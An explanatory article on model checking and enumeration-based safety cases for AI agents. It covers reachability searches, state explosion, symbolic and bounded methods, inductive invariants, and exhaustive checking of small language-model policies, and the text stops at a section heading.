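# When a Safety Argument Can Rest on Enumerating Everything an AI System Can Do

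## What does it mean to enumerate everything a system can do?

An enumeration argument for safety lists every state a system can reach, or every step it can take, and checks that none is unacceptable. If the list is complete and the check is sound, the system cannot do what the check rules out, even in unusual circumstances. Computer scientists have made such arguments since the early 1980s, when two pairs of researchers independently invented model checking. In model checking, a program explores every state of a mathematical model of a system and tests each one against a requirement. The standard textbook, Baier and Katoen's *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), describes its use on microchips, communication protocols, a NASA spacecraft and the storm surge barrier that protects Rotterdam's port.

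Some people who work on AI safety now apply the same reasoning to agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or paying a refund. Nobody can examine the inside of a large language model and predict what it will do in every situation. A complete list of the actions the surrounding software allows would make some of that prediction unnecessary.

### The vocabulary

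A **state** describes everything in a model that affects what can happen next. The state of a traffic light is the colour it is showing. The state of a running program is the value of each of its variables and the line it will execute next. An **action** is a step the system can take that may change the state, such as a vending machine accepting a coin. A **transition** is one particular change of state, such as the machine's move from "waiting for payment" to "choosing a drink" when it accepts the coin. In the models that Baier and Katoen describe, several transitions can leave the same state, and the model doesn't specify which one occurs or how likely each is. A proof about such a model therefore covers improbable transitions as well as probable ones.

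These ideas apply fairly easily to language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), treats an agent's state as including its progress on the task, its memory and its history of tool calls (requests that an outside program do something). It treats the agent's actions as transitions between states, and facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded" as labels on the states where they hold.

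The **reachable set** contains all the states a system can get to from its starting states by any sequence of available actions. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4*, from a course that uses model checking, illustrates it with a robot on an endless grid. The robot starts at (0, 5), and each move takes it one square north or one square diagonally southeast. The point (3, 3) is in the reachable set because the robot can get there with three southeast moves and one north. The point (−1, 5) is on the grid but not in the reachable set, because no move goes west.

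A **safety property** is a statement that something bad never happens, which a finite run can violate. The textbook example is the rule that a cash machine must never pay out before the customer has entered the correct PIN. An **invariant** is a condition true in every reachable state. Tripakis (2019), in *Verification, Reachability*, gives the example of a railway crossing where the gate must be down whenever a train is there. Every invariant is a safety property, but Baier and Katoen point out that the cash-machine rule is not an invariant as it stands. It concerns the order of two events, and the current state of a machine with banknotes in the tray does not show whether the PIN came first. The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state, here by recording that the machine has accepted a PIN.

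We can also use an invariant to answer a question about infinitely many states without listing them. The robot's grid has a danger zone, a circle of radius 3 around the point (0, 0). At the start, the robot's two coordinates add up to 5. A move north raises the sum by one and a move southeast leaves it unchanged, so the sum never falls below 5. Every point in the circle has a sum below 5, so the robot never enters it.

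### A refund agent with sixteen states

Suppose a shop runs an agent that can verify a customer's identity, issue a refund and escalate the case to a human. The state records whether the agent has verified the customer, how many refunds it has issued (0 to 3) and whether it has escalated the case, which makes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 combinations. The ordinary software around the agent allows a refund only if the agent has verified the customer and has issued fewer than two refunds. The agent can verify and escalate at most once each, and neither can be undone. It can still issue refunds after escalating.

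A state is bad if it contains a refund to an unverified customer or more than two refunds. To check that the agent never reaches a bad state, we start from the initial state, list every state that one allowed action leads to, and do the same for each new state until we find no more. In the table, U means unverified, V means verified, the digit is the number of refunds, and E means the case has been escalated.

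| State examined | Allowed actions and where they lead | New states |
|---|---|---|
| U0 (start) | verify → V0; escalate → U0E | V0, U0E |
| V0 | refund → V1; escalate → V0E | V1, V0E |
| U0E | verify → V0E | none |
| V1 | refund → V2; escalate → V1E | V2, V1E |
| V0E | refund → V1E | none |
| V2 | escalate → V2E | V2E |
| V1E | refund → V2E | none |
| V2E | no action left | none |

The search ends with eight reachable states. The other eight are U1, U2, U3 and their escalated versions, which all have a refund without verification, and V3 and V3E, which have a third refund. In this small example, the unreachable states are exactly the ones that break the rules. Most real models also have many harmless unreachable states, but a safety argument needs only that every bad state is unreachable.

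Now suppose a programmer deletes the verification check but leaves the limit of two refunds in place. From U0 the agent can go straight to U1 and then to U2, with or without escalating. The reachable set grows from eight states to twelve, and the four new states (U1, U2, U1E and U2E) are all bad. The four states with three refunds remain unreachable. A model checker would report the failure with a counterexample, a path from the start to a bad state, which here consists of a single refund action.

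The state in this example records just enough history for the check to work. An agent that refunds before verifying ends in V1, the same state it would reach by verifying first, but it must pass through U1 on the way, and the search finds the violation there. If verification could expire, a proper refund followed by an expiry would also lead to U1, and the check would raise a false alarm. The designer would then have to record whether the customer was verified at the time of each refund.

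Real agents do try to act too early. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a checker between five fairly small language models and the tools of a simulated shop, airline and phone company. Of the 1,702 calls the checker stopped, 411 lacked a required earlier step, and in most of those the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. The agents carried out no calls that the formal rules forbid when the checker was in place, compared with at least 33 without it.

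### Why testing gives a weaker conclusion

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and observing what happens. In the faulty refund agent, a run that takes every available step contains one verification, one escalation and two refunds, which can occur in twelve orders. In eight of them, at least one refund comes before verification, which exposes the fault immediately. In the other four, verification comes before both refunds, and the run looks correct. A tester whose scripts include only cooperative customers who prove their identity first could repeat them for years without seeing the fault.

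A careful tester could try every run of a system that has only twelve. Real software has far too many, which is why Baier and Katoen say that testing can show the presence of errors but never their absence. Their example is Deep Space 1, a NASA probe. Model checking had found five previously unknown errors in one module of its controller. A bug identical to one of these got past the tests and froze the software during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth. Testing does have one advantage, which is that it exercises the actual system, while a model checker examines only a description of it.

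### What the conclusion rests on

The eight-state search supports the statement "this agent never refunds an unverified customer" only if three premises hold:

1. The model includes every real behaviour.
2. The search checked every reachable state.
3. The forbidden states capture the harm.

A model can leave out real behaviour in ways that are hard to notice. Baier and Katoen describe three small processes that share a number. One adds 1 if the number is below 200, another subtracts 1 if it is above 0, and the last resets it to 0 when it equals 200. The number can reach −1, although these rules seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens when the subtracting process tests the number while it is 200, and the reset sets it to 0 before the subtraction takes place. A model misses this if it treats testing and changing the number as one indivisible step, which most computers do not guarantee.

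The refund agent has the same weakness. If two requests arrive together after one refund has gone out, both may read a count of 1 and pass the limit check, giving the customer three refunds. The sixteen-state model contains no such transition, so no search of it could find the problem.

Including behaviour that can never occur is a less serious error than omitting real behaviour. A safety property that holds for the larger set of behaviours still holds for the smaller, real one, although the extra behaviours can cause false alarms. A modeller who is unsure whether something can happen should therefore include it.

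You can easily confirm that the search checked every reachable state when the system is a table of eight rows. For a large system, a complete search depends on software that may contain bugs and on whether the states fit in the computer's memory. More computing power helps with this premise but not the other two.

People decide which states are forbidden, and a model checker tests only the requirements it is given. The refund agent could pay a verified customer who never bought anything, or send the right amount to the wrong account, and every state would still count as good because the states don't include the information needed to detect either mistake. Writing exact requirements is difficult even for specialists. Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalised the requirements for part of a telephone protocol, 55% of the original informal requirements turned out to be inconsistent.

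The *LEANGUARD* experiments give some idea of how large this gap can be for an agent. The team turned the software-enforceable parts of three written company policies into 45 formal rules, and no call that broke those rules got through. A language model acting as judge still found a breach of the written policies in 5.6% of the conversations, compared with 9.7% without the checker. The judge makes mistakes, so the 5.6% figure is rough, but the agent could plainly still breach the policies without breaking the formal rules. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee holds relative to the rules as reviewed, and only if the checker sees the true state of the environment and every consequential call passes through it.

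An enumeration argument is usually one part of a **safety case**, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, in this example that the agent never refunds an unverified customer. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as the program's code and the record of the search. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and here it has to defend all three premises. *Safety cases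 for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case must state its scope, the conditions under which it is valid. The full method is still a goal for the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls it an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### States, inputs and routes to harm

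A claim to have "checked everything" can refer to quite different lists. Each list needs its own completeness claim, which is the premise that the list leaves out nothing relevant. A proof about one list does not transfer to another.

The refund example enumerates the states and actions of the ordinary program around the language model. *Agentproof* (2026) does the same for workflow graphs, the diagrams of permitted steps that many developers use to build agents. Among 18 sample workflows, it found five with structural defects such as dead ends, and ten that lacked a human approval step when the policy required one. Its checks took less than a second even on graphs of 5,000 nodes, which is possible because the tool doesn't enumerate the language model's reasoning.

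The possible inputs to a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training, far outnumber the system's reachable states. The refund agent has eight reachable states, but its language model reads whatever customers write. If the model works with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 fragments. Checking the eight states does not show how the model will respond to a given message. States and inputs are easy to confuse when a tool tests the model itself. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each state the system reaches into a written prompt, gets an action from the model and follows the result. The method covers the task's reachable states under one fixed way of wording them, and those prompts are a tiny part of what the model could read.

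Other safety arguments enumerate routes to harm, the ways a system could contribute to something serious. For the refund agent, these might include a thief with stolen identity papers, a dishonest employee who handles escalated cases, or a reply that leaks another customer's address. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a template that starts from such a list. Using it involves identifying risk models, deriving test tasks from them, and connecting the results to a safety claim, in this case that the AI system is unable to do the harm. Anyone can confirm that a search through states is complete, because it stops when no unexamined state is left. But people draw on experience and imagination to list routes to harm, and nothing in the list shows that it is complete.

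## How does a model checker cover every reachable state?

The search that found the refund agent's eight states works on any system with finitely many states, and a computer can use it to check billions of states. Larger systems need methods that cover many states in one step or justify leaving some out. How much a clean result proves depends on the method, so anyone told that a system "passed model checking" needs to know which method produced the result.

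### Searching one state at a time

An explicit-state model checker stores and examines states individually. It keeps two collections. The **visited set** contains every state found so far, and the **frontier** contains the found states whose next steps the checker has not yet worked out. The search runs like this:

1. Test the starting states against the property and put them in both collections.
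2. Take one state out of the frontier and work out every state that a single action leads to.
3. Discard the ones already in the visited set.
4. Test the rest. If one violates the property, stop and report the path to it. Otherwise add them to both collections, each with a note of the state it came from.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the frontier is empty.

When the checker finds a bad state, it can follow the notes from step 4 back to the start, and that path is the counterexample. If the checker takes states from the frontier in the order it found them, the path is as short as possible. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes checking protocols for AI agents against eleven invariants with TLC, a widely used explicit-state checker, and then replaying each counterexample against a live implementation.

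The search must end on a finite system because each round removes one state from the frontier and step 3 prevents any state from entering it twice. When the frontier is empty, every action from a visited state leads to a visited state. No run can reach an unvisited state, so the result covers runs of any length.

*PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) is a recent example of how many states a model checker can cover. PaxosLease, a protocol from 2012, lets a group of computers grant one process at a time the exclusive right to act for a limited period. Two open-source databases used it, but nobody had model checked it. TLC found sequences of events that leave two processes holding the right at once. One is 39 states long and occurs only when a renewal, a restart and a delayed message coincide. Trencséni, who helped design the protocol, changed its rules, and TLC then found no violation in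 runs covering more than five billion distinct states.

Those runs covered groups with at most two processes competing for the right and three computers granting it. Trencséni stopped two larger searches after 3.9 and 4.5 billion states, while their frontiers were still growing. Neither had found a violation, but the unexplored states could have contained one, so the unfinished searches are only very large tests. For groups of other sizes, the case for the protocol rests on a written argument that no computer has checked in full.

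### State explosion

A system with k yes-or-no variables has 2^k possible states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, thirty give about a billion, and 270 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of these states may be unreachable, but the number of reachable states often grows exponentially too. For example, ten independent components with ten states each have ten billion combined states. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis call this the state explosion problem and say that model checking could be applied to complex systems only after researchers found ways to cope with it.

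*EPIC* (2026) shows how abruptly the number of states can grow. It presents a design for network switches that combine data from several computers as it travels through the network. The model is small: each computer sends three packets, and the network loses at most one. In one mode of the design, TLC checked an operation in 20 seconds and found about 900,000 distinct states. In another mode, the same operation had 439 million states and took 146 minutes.

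### Why there can be far fewer states than sequences

An agent that picks one of 20 tools at each of 30 steps can produce 20^30 sequences, or about 10^39. A computer that tried a billion every second would need around 10^22 years. But if the rules depend only on which tools the agent has already used, the state needs just 20 yes-or-no variables. That makes about a million states, and an explicit-state checker can visit them all in minutes.

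A model checker has fewer states to examine than there are sequences of actions, because many sequences lead to the same state. An agent that has searched the catalogue and then opened a customer's file is in the same state as one that did these in the opposite order, and the checker works out what can happen next only once. In the larger *EPIC* model, TLC generated 2.24 billion states, of which 439 million were distinct, so it reached each state about five times on average. The search went 115 levels deep, and even with only two choices at each step, there would be about 4 × 10^34 sequences of that length.

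All of this depends on how much history the state has to contain. If what happens next depends on the exact order of every earlier call, each sequence of calls ends in a different state, and the number of states goes back up to 10^39. This happens when the model includes a language model that reads the whole transcript before each choice. The sixteen-state model of the refund agent avoids this by leaving out the language model and treating every action the software permits as possible.

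### Leaving out orders and copies that make no difference

Suppose an agent must call ten tools once each, and no call affects another. The calls can happen in 3,628,800 orders. Together, these orders pass through 1,024 states, one for each set of completed calls, and they all end in the same state. **Partial-order reduction** follows just one order, which has eleven states. This is safe only if the calls are independent and the property cannot fail in one of the skipped states. In the refund agent, verifying and escalating are independent, but verifying and refunding are not, because verification makes a refund possible.

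**Symmetry reduction** merges states that differ only in which of several identical parts is doing what. Ten identical workers that can each be idle, busy or finished have 3^10 = 59,049 states. If only the number of workers in each condition matters, 66 remain. The parts must be interchangeable. In PaxosLease, the computers that grant the lease are interchangeable, but the processes competing for it are not, because the protocol uses their identity numbers to break ties.

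Burch, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992) that methods based on reordering deal with only one source of state explosion. These methods don't help with a circuit whose parts all change together on each clock tick, because there are no different orders to merge.

### Describing whole sets of states with a formula

Burch and colleagues used a **symbolic model checker**, which describes sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state. The formula "x is less than 1,000", for example, describes a thousand whole numbers without naming each one. The checker starts with a formula for the starting states. It then computes a formula for every state reachable from these in one step, merges the two, and repeats until the formula stops changing. Each round covers all the states a given number of steps from the start, whether there are ten of them or 10^20.

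The method needs a compact way to write the formulas. Burch and colleagues used binary decision diagrams, which work like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions. A bank with fifty accounts, each either open or closed and either overdrawn or not, has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. A diagram with just a hundred questions, two about each account in turn, can pick out all the states in which some open account is overdrawn.

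The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of its questions. If the questions about which accounts are open all come before any about overdrafts, the diagram needs a separate branch for almost every combination of open accounts, or about 10^15 branches. Finding a good order can take a lot of time or manual work, and some sets have no compact diagram in any order.

In the landmark result, Burch and colleagues checked simple processor circuits that read two numbers from a set of four registers, combine them and write the answer back. The registers ranged from 1 to 12 bits wide. The 12-bit circuit has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states, far too many for any checker that lists them. The diagram grew only in proportion to the number of bits, because the circuit passes a small, fixed amount of information from one bit position to the next, such as the carry in an addition. Multiplication passes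 much more, and Burch and colleagues expected that adding it would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. Whether a symbolic checker can handle a system therefore depends more on the system's regularity than on its number of states.

### Checking up to a fixed number of steps

**Bounded model checking** asks whether the system can go wrong within a chosen number of steps, k. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, introduced it in 1999. The checker writes the question as one large logical formula. For k = 2 and a safety property, the formula is:

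Start(s0) and Step(s0, s1) and Step(s1, s2) and (Bad(s0) or Bad(s1) or Bad(s2))

Here s0, s1 and s2 stand for three unknown states. The formula requires that s0 is a starting state, that the system can move from each state to the next, and that at least one of the three is bad. The checker passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver finds such values, they give a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the system cannot fail within two steps.

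Biere and colleagues compared the method with older checkers based on decision diagrams, using a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers. They checked its output one bit at a time. One decision-diagram checker ran for more than 17 hours on the eighth bit without finishing, and another needed over a gigabyte of memory on the ninth. The fastest SAT solver proved all sixteen bits correct in about 18 minutes.

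However, a check bounded at k steps can miss a fault that takes more than k steps to reach. Suppose a programmer sets the refund agent's limit to three refunds by mistake. The agent now needs four steps to reach a bad state: one verification and three refunds. A check with k = 3 finds nothing wrong, but raising k to 4 reveals the fault.

A bounded check is a full proof if every reachable state can be reached within k steps. The correct refund agent can take at most four steps, so k = 4 is enough. For larger systems, the necessary k is often hard to find. Biere and colleagues found it for a circuit that shifts data between registers, but not for one that shares a resource among several users. For the second circuit, they could report only that there was no counterexample of length 5 or 10, the lengths they tried.

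### What an approximate model can prove

A model that includes every real behaviour, and possibly some that cannot occur, is an **over-approximation**. A model that includes only some of the real behaviours is an under-approximation. Bounded checks belong to the second kind whenever k is too small to reach everything, and so do searches that somebody stops early. The two kinds support opposite conclusions:

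| Model | The search finds no bad state | The search finds a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The real system is safe | The alarm may be false |
| Under-approximation | The omitted behaviour may still be unsafe | The real system can fail |

A safety argument that rests on enumeration needs either an exact model or an over-approximation, because the model's states must include every state the real system can reach. An under-approximation leaves out some of those states, and one of them may be unsafe.

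Over-approximation works for properties that must hold in every run, which include all safety properties. It can mislead when we need to show that something is possible. For example, if we want to show that a customer can always reach a human, the route the checker finds may exist only in the model.

### Grouping states, and splitting the groups when an alarm is false

An **abstraction** groups real states and represents each group with one abstract state. To make it an over-approximation, the checker lets one abstract state lead to another if some real state in the first group can lead to some real state in the second.

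Suppose the shop rewrites its refund software so that each case moves forward through stages 1 to 50. The software allows refunds only at stage 50, and a case can enter that stage only after the agent has verified the customer. The software no longer checks verification when it pays a refund. The state records whether the agent has verified the customer, whether it has issued a refund, and the stage, so there are 2 × 2 × 50 = 200 combinations. A state is bad if the agent has issued a refund without verifying the customer.

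We start by ignoring the stage, which leaves four groups of fifty states. One group contains every state with an unverified customer and no refund, including "unverified, no refund, stage 50". The real system never reaches that state, but the software would allow a refund from it. The abstract model therefore permits a refund to an unverified customer, and the checker raises an alarm.

We then replay the alarm on the real system. The case starts at stage 1, where the software refuses refunds, so the alarm is false. It arose because the group mixes states that allow a refund with states that don't. We split every group into "stage 50" and "earlier", which makes eight groups, and search again from the start. Four groups are now reachable:

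- unverified, no refund, earlier stage
- verified, no refund, earlier stage
- verified, no refund, stage 50
- verified, refund issued, stage 50

None is bad, so the real system is safe. The same eight groups would be enough if the software had 50,000 stages.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this cycle in their 2000 paper *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their program builds a first abstraction from the conditions that appear in the design and checks it. If the check raises an alarm, the program tests whether the real system can follow the same path. If it can't, the program splits a group to remove that path and checks again. Finding the split that adds the fewest new groups is computationally very hard, so the program uses a reasonably good one.

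Researchers tested a new model checker on a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code and 500 latches. Each latch stores one bit, so the design has up to 2^500 states, or about 10^150. Two existing symbolic checkers had failed on it. The new program simplified 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined this simplified version three times and found a subtle error. This is impressive debugging, but finding one error doesn't prove the rest of a design correct.

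### Proving that no step leads out of a safe set

The robot on the endless grid, whose two coordinates always add up to at least 5, shows how to prove safety without any search. The condition on the sum is an **inductive invariant**, which means that it passes two tests:

1. It holds in every starting state.
2. If it holds in a state, it still holds after any single step from that state.

If an inductive invariant also excludes every bad state, the system is safe in runs of any length.

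A property can be true in every reachable state and still fail the second test, as "the robot is outside the danger zone" does. The point (1, −3) is outside the circle of radius 3, but a move north from there leads to (1, −2), which is inside. The robot never reaches (1, −3), because that point's coordinates add up to −2, but the property alone doesn't rule the point out. A state like this is called a counterexample to induction, and finding one means we need a stronger condition, such as the one on the sum.

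IC3, an algorithm that many hardware checkers use, searches for inductive invariants. It builds a series of over-approximations of the states reachable within one step, two steps and so on. When one of these sets contains a state that could lead to an unsafe state, IC3 works backwards to see whether the system can reach it. If not, IC3 adds a condition that excludes that state and as many similar ones as it can. It has found an invariant when two neighbouring sets in the series are identical, because no step then leads out of that set. As *IC3-Evolve* (2026) explains, the output is either a counterexample we can replay or an invariant we can check. A second program can confirm the invariant without repeating the search, so we don't have to trust that the checker was free of bugs.

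Finding the invariant is the difficult part. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a circuit adds three numbers in two different orders, and the task is to prove that the answers always match. The proof needs only one extra condition, that the intermediate sums in the two halves of the circuit agree. An engineer would see this at once, but IC3 describes states bit by bit, and the number of conditions it needs in that form grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

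Su and colleagues asked a language model, ChatGPT-5.2, to propose the extra conditions. When a proposal failed, their system returned the counterexample and asked for another. A conventional checker had to prove every condition, so a wrong guess could waste time but not produce a false proof. The rules also forbade the language model to change the design or add unproved assumptions, either of which could have made the proof worthless.

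They tested the method on three small processors. Existing tools had proved 146 of 222 checks and had failed on the other 76 after five hours each. The new method proved all 43 unsolved checks on two of the processors, though one proof finished after the time limit. For multiplication and division, these checks used a simplified stand-in for the arithmetic, and the method failed on the eight checks that used the real arithmetic. It also failed on all 33 unsolved checks for the third processor, which handles numbers one bit at a time. Errors on that processor can take nearly 100 steps to appear, so the quick bounded checks meant to weed out bad guesses often missed them.

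### Programs with no limit on their states

A program that can use unlimited memory may have infinitely many states, so a search through them may never end. No general method can get around this, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the **halting problem**, which is to determine correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program will stop. We could then write another program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

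The same limit applies to safety properties. If we add an instruction that pays a refund to the end of any program that never pays one, the new program pays a refund exactly when the original would have stopped. A checker that could always decide whether a program ever pays a refund could therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every question about what a program computes, except those that have the same answer for all programs.

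These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, a program that starts an unbounded counter at 0 and keeps adding 2 has infinitely many states, but "the counter is even" is an inductive invariant, so the counter never reaches 7. A tool for general programs may prove the property, find a counterexample, or stop without an answer, and only a proof supports a safety argument.

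Eight gigabytes of memory can be in about 2^64,000,000,000 states, which is far too many to search in practice, even though a search of any finite memory would end in principle. Software is easier to check if it is written to keep its state small, with limits on every counter and queue. *TraceFix* (2026), which uses TLC to check how several AI agents coordinate, sets a maximum length for each message queue and treats any run that would exceed it as a violation. If the check finds no violation, it has also proved that the queues never exceed their limits, so the limits did not exclude any behaviour from the search.

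## Can a language model be queried in every state it can reach?

To search a system's states, a model checker needs the steps that can follow each one. For ordinary software, we can get these from the code. With a language model, we can instead place the model in each state and record what it does. If there are few enough states, this gives a complete account of the model's behaviour in that system without anyone having to understand how it makes its choices.

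In October 2025, Dennis Gross, Helge Spieker and Arnaud Gotlieb of Simula Research Laboratory tried to query a language model in every state it could reach, in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. A **policy** is the rule that picks an action from the current state or history. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a program of the same name that checks policies learned through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The Simula team extended the program to policies that consist of a language model.

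### Turning a model's answers into a Markov chain

One of the team's tasks, Frozen Lake, uses a four-by-four grid of squares, numbered 0 to 15 from the top left. An agent starts on square 0 and tries to reach a frisbee on square 15 without falling into the water at 5, 7, 11 or 12. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other with equal probability. If a move would take it off the grid, it stays where it is.

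The policy has three parts, which run in sequence:

1. The **state encoder** writes the current state into a fixed prompt, here the rules of the game followed by the number of the agent's square.
2. The language model returns some text.
3. The **action parser** looks for an action in that text. If it finds none, it can fall back on a default action.

Fixing the policy's action in every state produces an **induced Markov chain**, in which each state has one fixed set of probabilities for the next state. COOL-MC builds this chain by searching outwards from the initial state, much as an explicit-state checker does, but it follows only the policy's action in each state, so it never queries the language model about a state that the policy cannot reach.

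Storm, a model checker for systems with probabilities, then calculates the chance that the chain ever enters a bad state. Write p(s) for the chance of eventually falling in from square s. Suppose the model answers RIGHT on square 14, in the bottom row next to the frisbee. The agent reaches the frisbee, slips up to square 10, or bumps against the lower edge and stays on 14, so:

p(14) = ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × p(10) + ⅓ × p(14)

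This makes p(14) half of p(10). Every square gives an equation of this kind, and Storm solves them all together. The answer is exact apart from a small rounding error, whereas playing the game many times would give only an estimate.

### What five small models did

The team tested five open models with 1.5 to about 8 billion parameters on Frozen Lake and two other small tasks, one where a taxi must not run out of fuel and one where a trader in a simplified stock market must not go bankrupt. For comparison, they also checked a neural network trained on each task by reinforcement learning. The table gives the probability of each bad outcome.

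| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after five hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The chains were small. The largest, for Llama in the stock market, had 691 states and 1,899 transitions and took 11 minutes. Running the language models took almost all of the time. Gemma 3n needed three seconds for the 17 states of Frozen Lake (sixteen squares and one state for the end of the game). DeepSeek's model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the same 17 states, or about 15 minutes per state. At that speed, an agent with a million states would take almost 30 years to check on one machine.

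Mistral's 0 on Frozen Lake is the best score in its column only because its agent never leaves the top row, which has no water and no frisbee. Its chain had four states and ten transitions, which is only possible if the model answered UP on every square of that row. Since nothing lies above the row, the agent stays put or slips sideways. The trained network's 0.18 is much better than it seems, because Gross (2026) calculated in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* that no policy can reach the frisbee with a probability above 0.822. Even an ideal player therefore fails about 18% of the time.

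A system can pass almost any safety check by doing nothing useful, so the check also needs a requirement about the task. Storm can test both at once, for example by calculating the probability that the agent reaches the frisbee without falling in first. Mistral's policy would score 0 on that test.

DeepSeek's score of 0 in the taxi task reflects both the model and the fallback rule. The chain had six states, and in two of them the model failed to give a valid action, so the rule supplied one. A different rule could have left the taxi without fuel.

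### Newer models as authors of policies

These five models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. Gross had two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the numerical weights of small neural networks, which then served as the policies in place of the language models. Across three tasks and 18 runs, every network achieved the highest possible probability of success at the first attempt. A finished network runs quickly and doesn't change, so anyone can reproduce the check.

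These experiments also show that an average over states can be misleading. In a taxi task with up to 8,560 states, two networks chose the best action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. Another network had to finish two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel, and it initially did so with probability 1. A round of corrections then raised its share of best actions from 38% to 98%, but that probability fell to 0. Checking with Storm revealed the failure, and one more round of corrections fixed it.

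Even a perfect result covers only the states in the model. Gross took six networks that always completed two taxi jobs and checked them again with three jobs. Four still succeeded every time, but the other two always failed. The original check ended with the second job, so it did not include the states in which those two networks failed.

### When the same prompt gets different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program then draws one at random. The Simula team fixed the seed, the number that determines the random draws, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. With another seed, a model might choose differently on some squares, which would change the chain and the result.

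A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Deployed agents rarely run at zero. In the tests described in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ran at a temperature of 1.0 because most providers use that as their default.

A Markov chain can include this randomness if we know how likely each action is in each state. That is easy if the model answers with a single word and the software reports the probability of each word. If the model writes a passage of reasoning first, we have to add up the probabilities of all the passages that lead to each action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, explored the texts a model might write after "The player won because". With Mistral 7B, exploring five more tokens produced about 260,000 states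 and took over 13 hours. To keep the number that low, their program followed at most 15 tokens at each step and stopped once these covered 80% of the probability. Over five steps, such a search can leave out two-thirds or more of the total probability, and the omitted texts could contain anything.

Random draws cause a deeper problem for a claim that something never happens, because the formula that produces the probabilities gives every token a value above zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the model has some chance of choosing any action the parser accepts, in any state. A proof that an action is impossible must then rely on the enclosing software, not on how the model usually behaves.

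Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but the answers can still vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

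Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0 on a computer, because the 0.1 is lost in the rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and that the chips add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. An answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that they change the chosen token only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied.

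Hardware has a similar effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same questions at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations. The variation disappeared when they replaced the usual 16-bit arithmetic with more precise 32-bit arithmetic.

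One changed answer can invalidate a proof. If the policy that always answers UP on Frozen Lake switches to LEFT on square 1, the agent can slip down into the water at square 5, and its probability of eventually falling in rises from 0 to 1. The probability is still 1 if the policy answers LEFT on only one visit in a thousand, because the game has no time limit and the agent keeps returning to square 1.

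Engineers can fix this problem, but the fix slows processing. When Thinking Machines Lab forced the chips to add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version, which also accepts a fixed seed for each request. A developer who controls the servers can therefore meet this condition, but a customer who rents access to a model usually has to rely on the provider.

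### One wording, one parser, one version

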